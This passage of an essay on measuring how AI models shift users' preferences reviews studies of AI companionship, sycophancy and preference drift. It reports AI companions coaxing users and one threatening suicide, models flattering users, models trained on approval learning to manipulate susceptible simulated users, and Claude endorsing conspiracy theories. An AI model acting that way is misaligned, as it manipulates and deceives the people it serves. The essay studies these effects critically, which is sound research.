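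To tell these apart, an investigator has to measure how much Alice cared about her health before she had the assistant and how much she cares now. He also needs a comparison group, because six months of ordinary life change people too. The best way to get one is to randomly assign people to this assistant, a different one, or none. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average at the start, so he can estimate the assistant's average effect just by comparing them at the end. He still needs the earlier measurements to find out which people changed.

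He should also ask separately what Alice believes about burgers and how much she would give up for her health. He can then correct any false beliefs she has and ask again what she wants to eat. If she goes back to salads, her fundamental preference probably never changed.

Finally, he should ask her some months later whether she approves of her new attitude and of how she acquired it. Her approval would prove little, as with Oscar and his stamps, but regret would be a warning sign.

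### Questions that change the answers

The way people are asked what they want can affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive it rather than how many die, although the odds were identical. Answers also depend on the order of the questions, and on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

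These effects might distort only the measurement, but answering can also change the preference itself. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose Ines is undecided between her two jobs, and an investigator makes her choose one before she tries an assistant. If she picks the observatory, she may want it more from then on. The second questionnaire would then detect a change that the first one caused.

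A comparison group that answers the same questions solves this problem only if the questions affect both groups equally. A survey about loneliness might make people with an AI companion rely on it more. Investigators can test for this by skipping the first survey for a random half of each group. If the companion seems to raise people's wish for AI company by 8 points among those who took the first survey and by 3 points among those who didn't, much of the 8-point effect depends on having answered the questions.

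### How much people change without being pushed

Even when nobody tries to influence them, people give different answers on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks.

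Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less the person's two models agreed, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of -0.12). Each model was fitted to only 60 answers, so some disagreement is bound to be estimation error, but that would not explain why the disagreement grows with time.

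Some participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could mean they had worked out what they thought, or that they were tired and had found a shortcut. Others kept using many features and changing the weights. Keswani and colleagues conclude that investigators cannot tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

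The instability also made people harder to predict. One of the AI models, which learned from each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

Therefore, if Alice answers one question differently after a month with her assistant, that is very weak evidence that the assistant changed her. Comparing large random groups is more informative, because random changes of mind go in both directions and largely cancel out, so a consistent difference between the groups is hard to explain as noise. The kidney study lasted only two weeks and concerned hypothetical patients, so it probably doesn't capture how much people's preferences about their own lives drift over a year.

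### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI companionship that had most of the features Alice's investigator would want. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a steering vector to its internal activity at different strengths. A steering vector is a set of numbers that pushes the model's responses in a certain direction. They randomised which version each person used, whether the conversations were about emotional or political topics, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

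The trial distinguished liking, which is how pleasant an experience is, from wanting, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together but can separate, as in an addict who craves a drug and no longer enjoys it. The table shows how people who used the warm versions differed from those who used the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first session | +11 |
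| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 |

The difference in future intentions takes account of what people said before the trial, so it is good evidence that the warm versions changed people's stated intentions. The effect was largest for moderately warm versions. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had a single session, the warm versions had no detectable effect on intentions a month later.

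There is less evidence that warmth increases wanting over time. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the last week, when everybody was about to lose daily access. It rose only slightly faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues also offered people extra time at the end to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent took it, with no significant difference between the warm and cold groups.

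Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, and found that 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Their figures imply that about 68 per cent of people wanted it more over time and about 41 per cent liked it less, so about 28 per cent would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed both changes. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

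It is unclear whether anyone's fundamental preferences changed. People who used the warm versions became more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, and someone who wants a companion because she thinks it has feelings may lose interest if she stops believing that. Others may have discovered that they enjoy such conversations, like Sobel's person who had never tasted pineapple. An investigator could distinguish these explanations by giving a random half of the participants good evidence about whether the AI has feelings and seeing whether they still want its company.

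The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. By those measures, people had acquired a stronger wish for something that did them no good. That conclusion doesn't automatically follow on an idealised-preference account, because questionnaires about mood and loneliness don't measure whether someone would want a companion on reflection. Most people who want to write a novel would still want to after learning that it won't make them less anxious.

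Commercial companions can put much more pressure on users than the versions in this trial. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. These accounts show which tactics an investigator should look for, but 16 diaries without a comparison group can't show how much the tactics changed what users wanted.

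### Flattery and the feeling of being right

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with users too readily or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

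In two of these experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would have thought them in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Compared with the other replies, the flattering ones had these effects:

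| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +62% | -28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a human or an AI | +43% | -21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +25% | -10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they already had opinions about them. A friendly tone made no significant difference, and neither did believing that a person had written the reply, so warning users that they are talking to an AI may not protect them.

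The comparison group also received advice, from a model or reply that did not flatter them, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from the other advice making them less sure. A third group that received no advice would have helped to separate these effects. Still, the kind of advice people received affected their judgment after a single exchange.

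This is mainly a change in belief and intention. A man who decides after talking to an assistant that he owes his brother no apology may care about his brother as much as ever, and just think he did nothing wrong. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If that explains the effect, the man's ideal self, who would know how his brother felt, might still want to apologise.

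In the preprint's two experiments, participants still rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding it for flattery.

### Thumbs up and later regret

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the susceptible users while treating the others normally. Simulated users have no preferences to change, so the experiments did not show how such manipulation affects people.

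In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on real people in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used an AI model to read and classify them, looking for signs that Claude might be giving someone a distorted picture of reality, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values.

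Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

The classifier also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for example by ending relationships. In another 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of them had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, and some wrote "it wasn't me".

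In this sample, the classifier found no clear case of someone making a moral judgment that was not authentically theirs. Sharma and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show there were none, because they could see only one conversation at a time. Someone who realises a year later that she has taken on an assistant's view of her marriage is unlikely to return to that conversation to say so.

Their definitions would also miss some of the most important changes. They count an action or judgment as distorted if it conflicts with the person's own values. This works for someone who sends a cruel message and immediately wishes she hadn't. But if an assistant had gradually made her value bluntness over kindness, the message would fit her new values. To classify it as distorted, an investigator would need a record of her earlier values and a reason to give them priority.

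Regret was also least common where it would have been most useful. Most users who adopted conspiracy theories went on believing them, like Bob after his conversion. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than usual for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was lower than usual when users seemed to have acted against their values, probably because they had noticed.

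Developers train assistants using preference models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. To see what such a model rewards, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best answer from samples of various sizes. Picking from larger samples made little difference to how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. The preference model therefore neither favoured nor penalised such answers, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might have favoured them.

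There was no comparison group, so none of this shows how often Claude caused the changes. A user who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and another assistant or a friend might have agreed with him too.

### What each design can detect

| Design | Choice | Belief | Fundamental preference | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated kidney choices (Keswani and colleagues) | Changed without deliberate influence | Not shown | Unclear, since tiredness could explain the new weights | Not shown |
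| Trial of warm and cold AI (Kirk and colleagues) | Changed intentions, but no clear effect on goodbyes | Changed, about AI consciousness | Possible, but new beliefs or experience could explain it | Not shown |
| Companion diaries (Chen and Hiniker) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Some users objected to what the companions did |
| Flattery experiments (Cheng and colleagues) | Changed intentions | Changed, about who was in the right | Not shown | Higher ratings straight afterwards, which is not reflective endorsement |
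| Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Some users acted on Claude's advice | Some users adopted false beliefs, though Claude may not have caused them | Not shown | Some regret, and much continued belief |

### What developers promise

Some developers have published rules about their users' longer-term interests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is dated January 2026 and describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. (Carlsmith also wrote *On the limits of idealized values*.) Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless this is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the user "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who wants some code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but one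 who has said she wants to become a better programmer may not be.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* states that OpenAI intends to optimise its models' responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This is partly a promise about the company's aims, which no survey of users can verify, because a company with good intentions could still produce a model that people use compulsively. An outsider would need to see which measures the company rewards in training. Time spent with a model is easy to record, but deciding how much of it is non-beneficial requires an account of what benefits users.

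Anthropic's rule about reliance is closer to an idealised-preference account, because it depends on what the person would endorse. The existing studies test it only indirectly. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions increased people's reliance on the AI by 2.7 points out of 100, but a programmer who is glad to rely on Claude for code would also score highly on that measure. Thumbs-up ratings show what people approve of at the time. Measuring regret would test the rule more directly, but it would miss people who would regret their reliance if they thought about it but never do.

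Investigators could test the rule more directly by asking people, before they start using an assistant, which kinds of reliance they would welcome, then showing them an accurate record of their use a year later and asking again. Suppose a woman said at the start that she didn't want to depend on an AI for every decision, but the record shows that she came to do so. If she regrets it, that is strong evidence that her reliance fails Anthropic's test. If she is content with it, her earlier and later views conflict, and she may be content only because of the assistant's influence.

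A researcher could ask a random half of the users to go without the assistant for a month before they answer, in case its daily influence affects what they say. Even then, the answers would come from actual people with somewhat better information and a little more distance, not from their ideal selves. The answers would also be hard to interpret if the month itself changed people's minds. A woman who no longer misses her AI companion may have recovered from a dependence, or she may have stopped wanting it because she couldn't have it.
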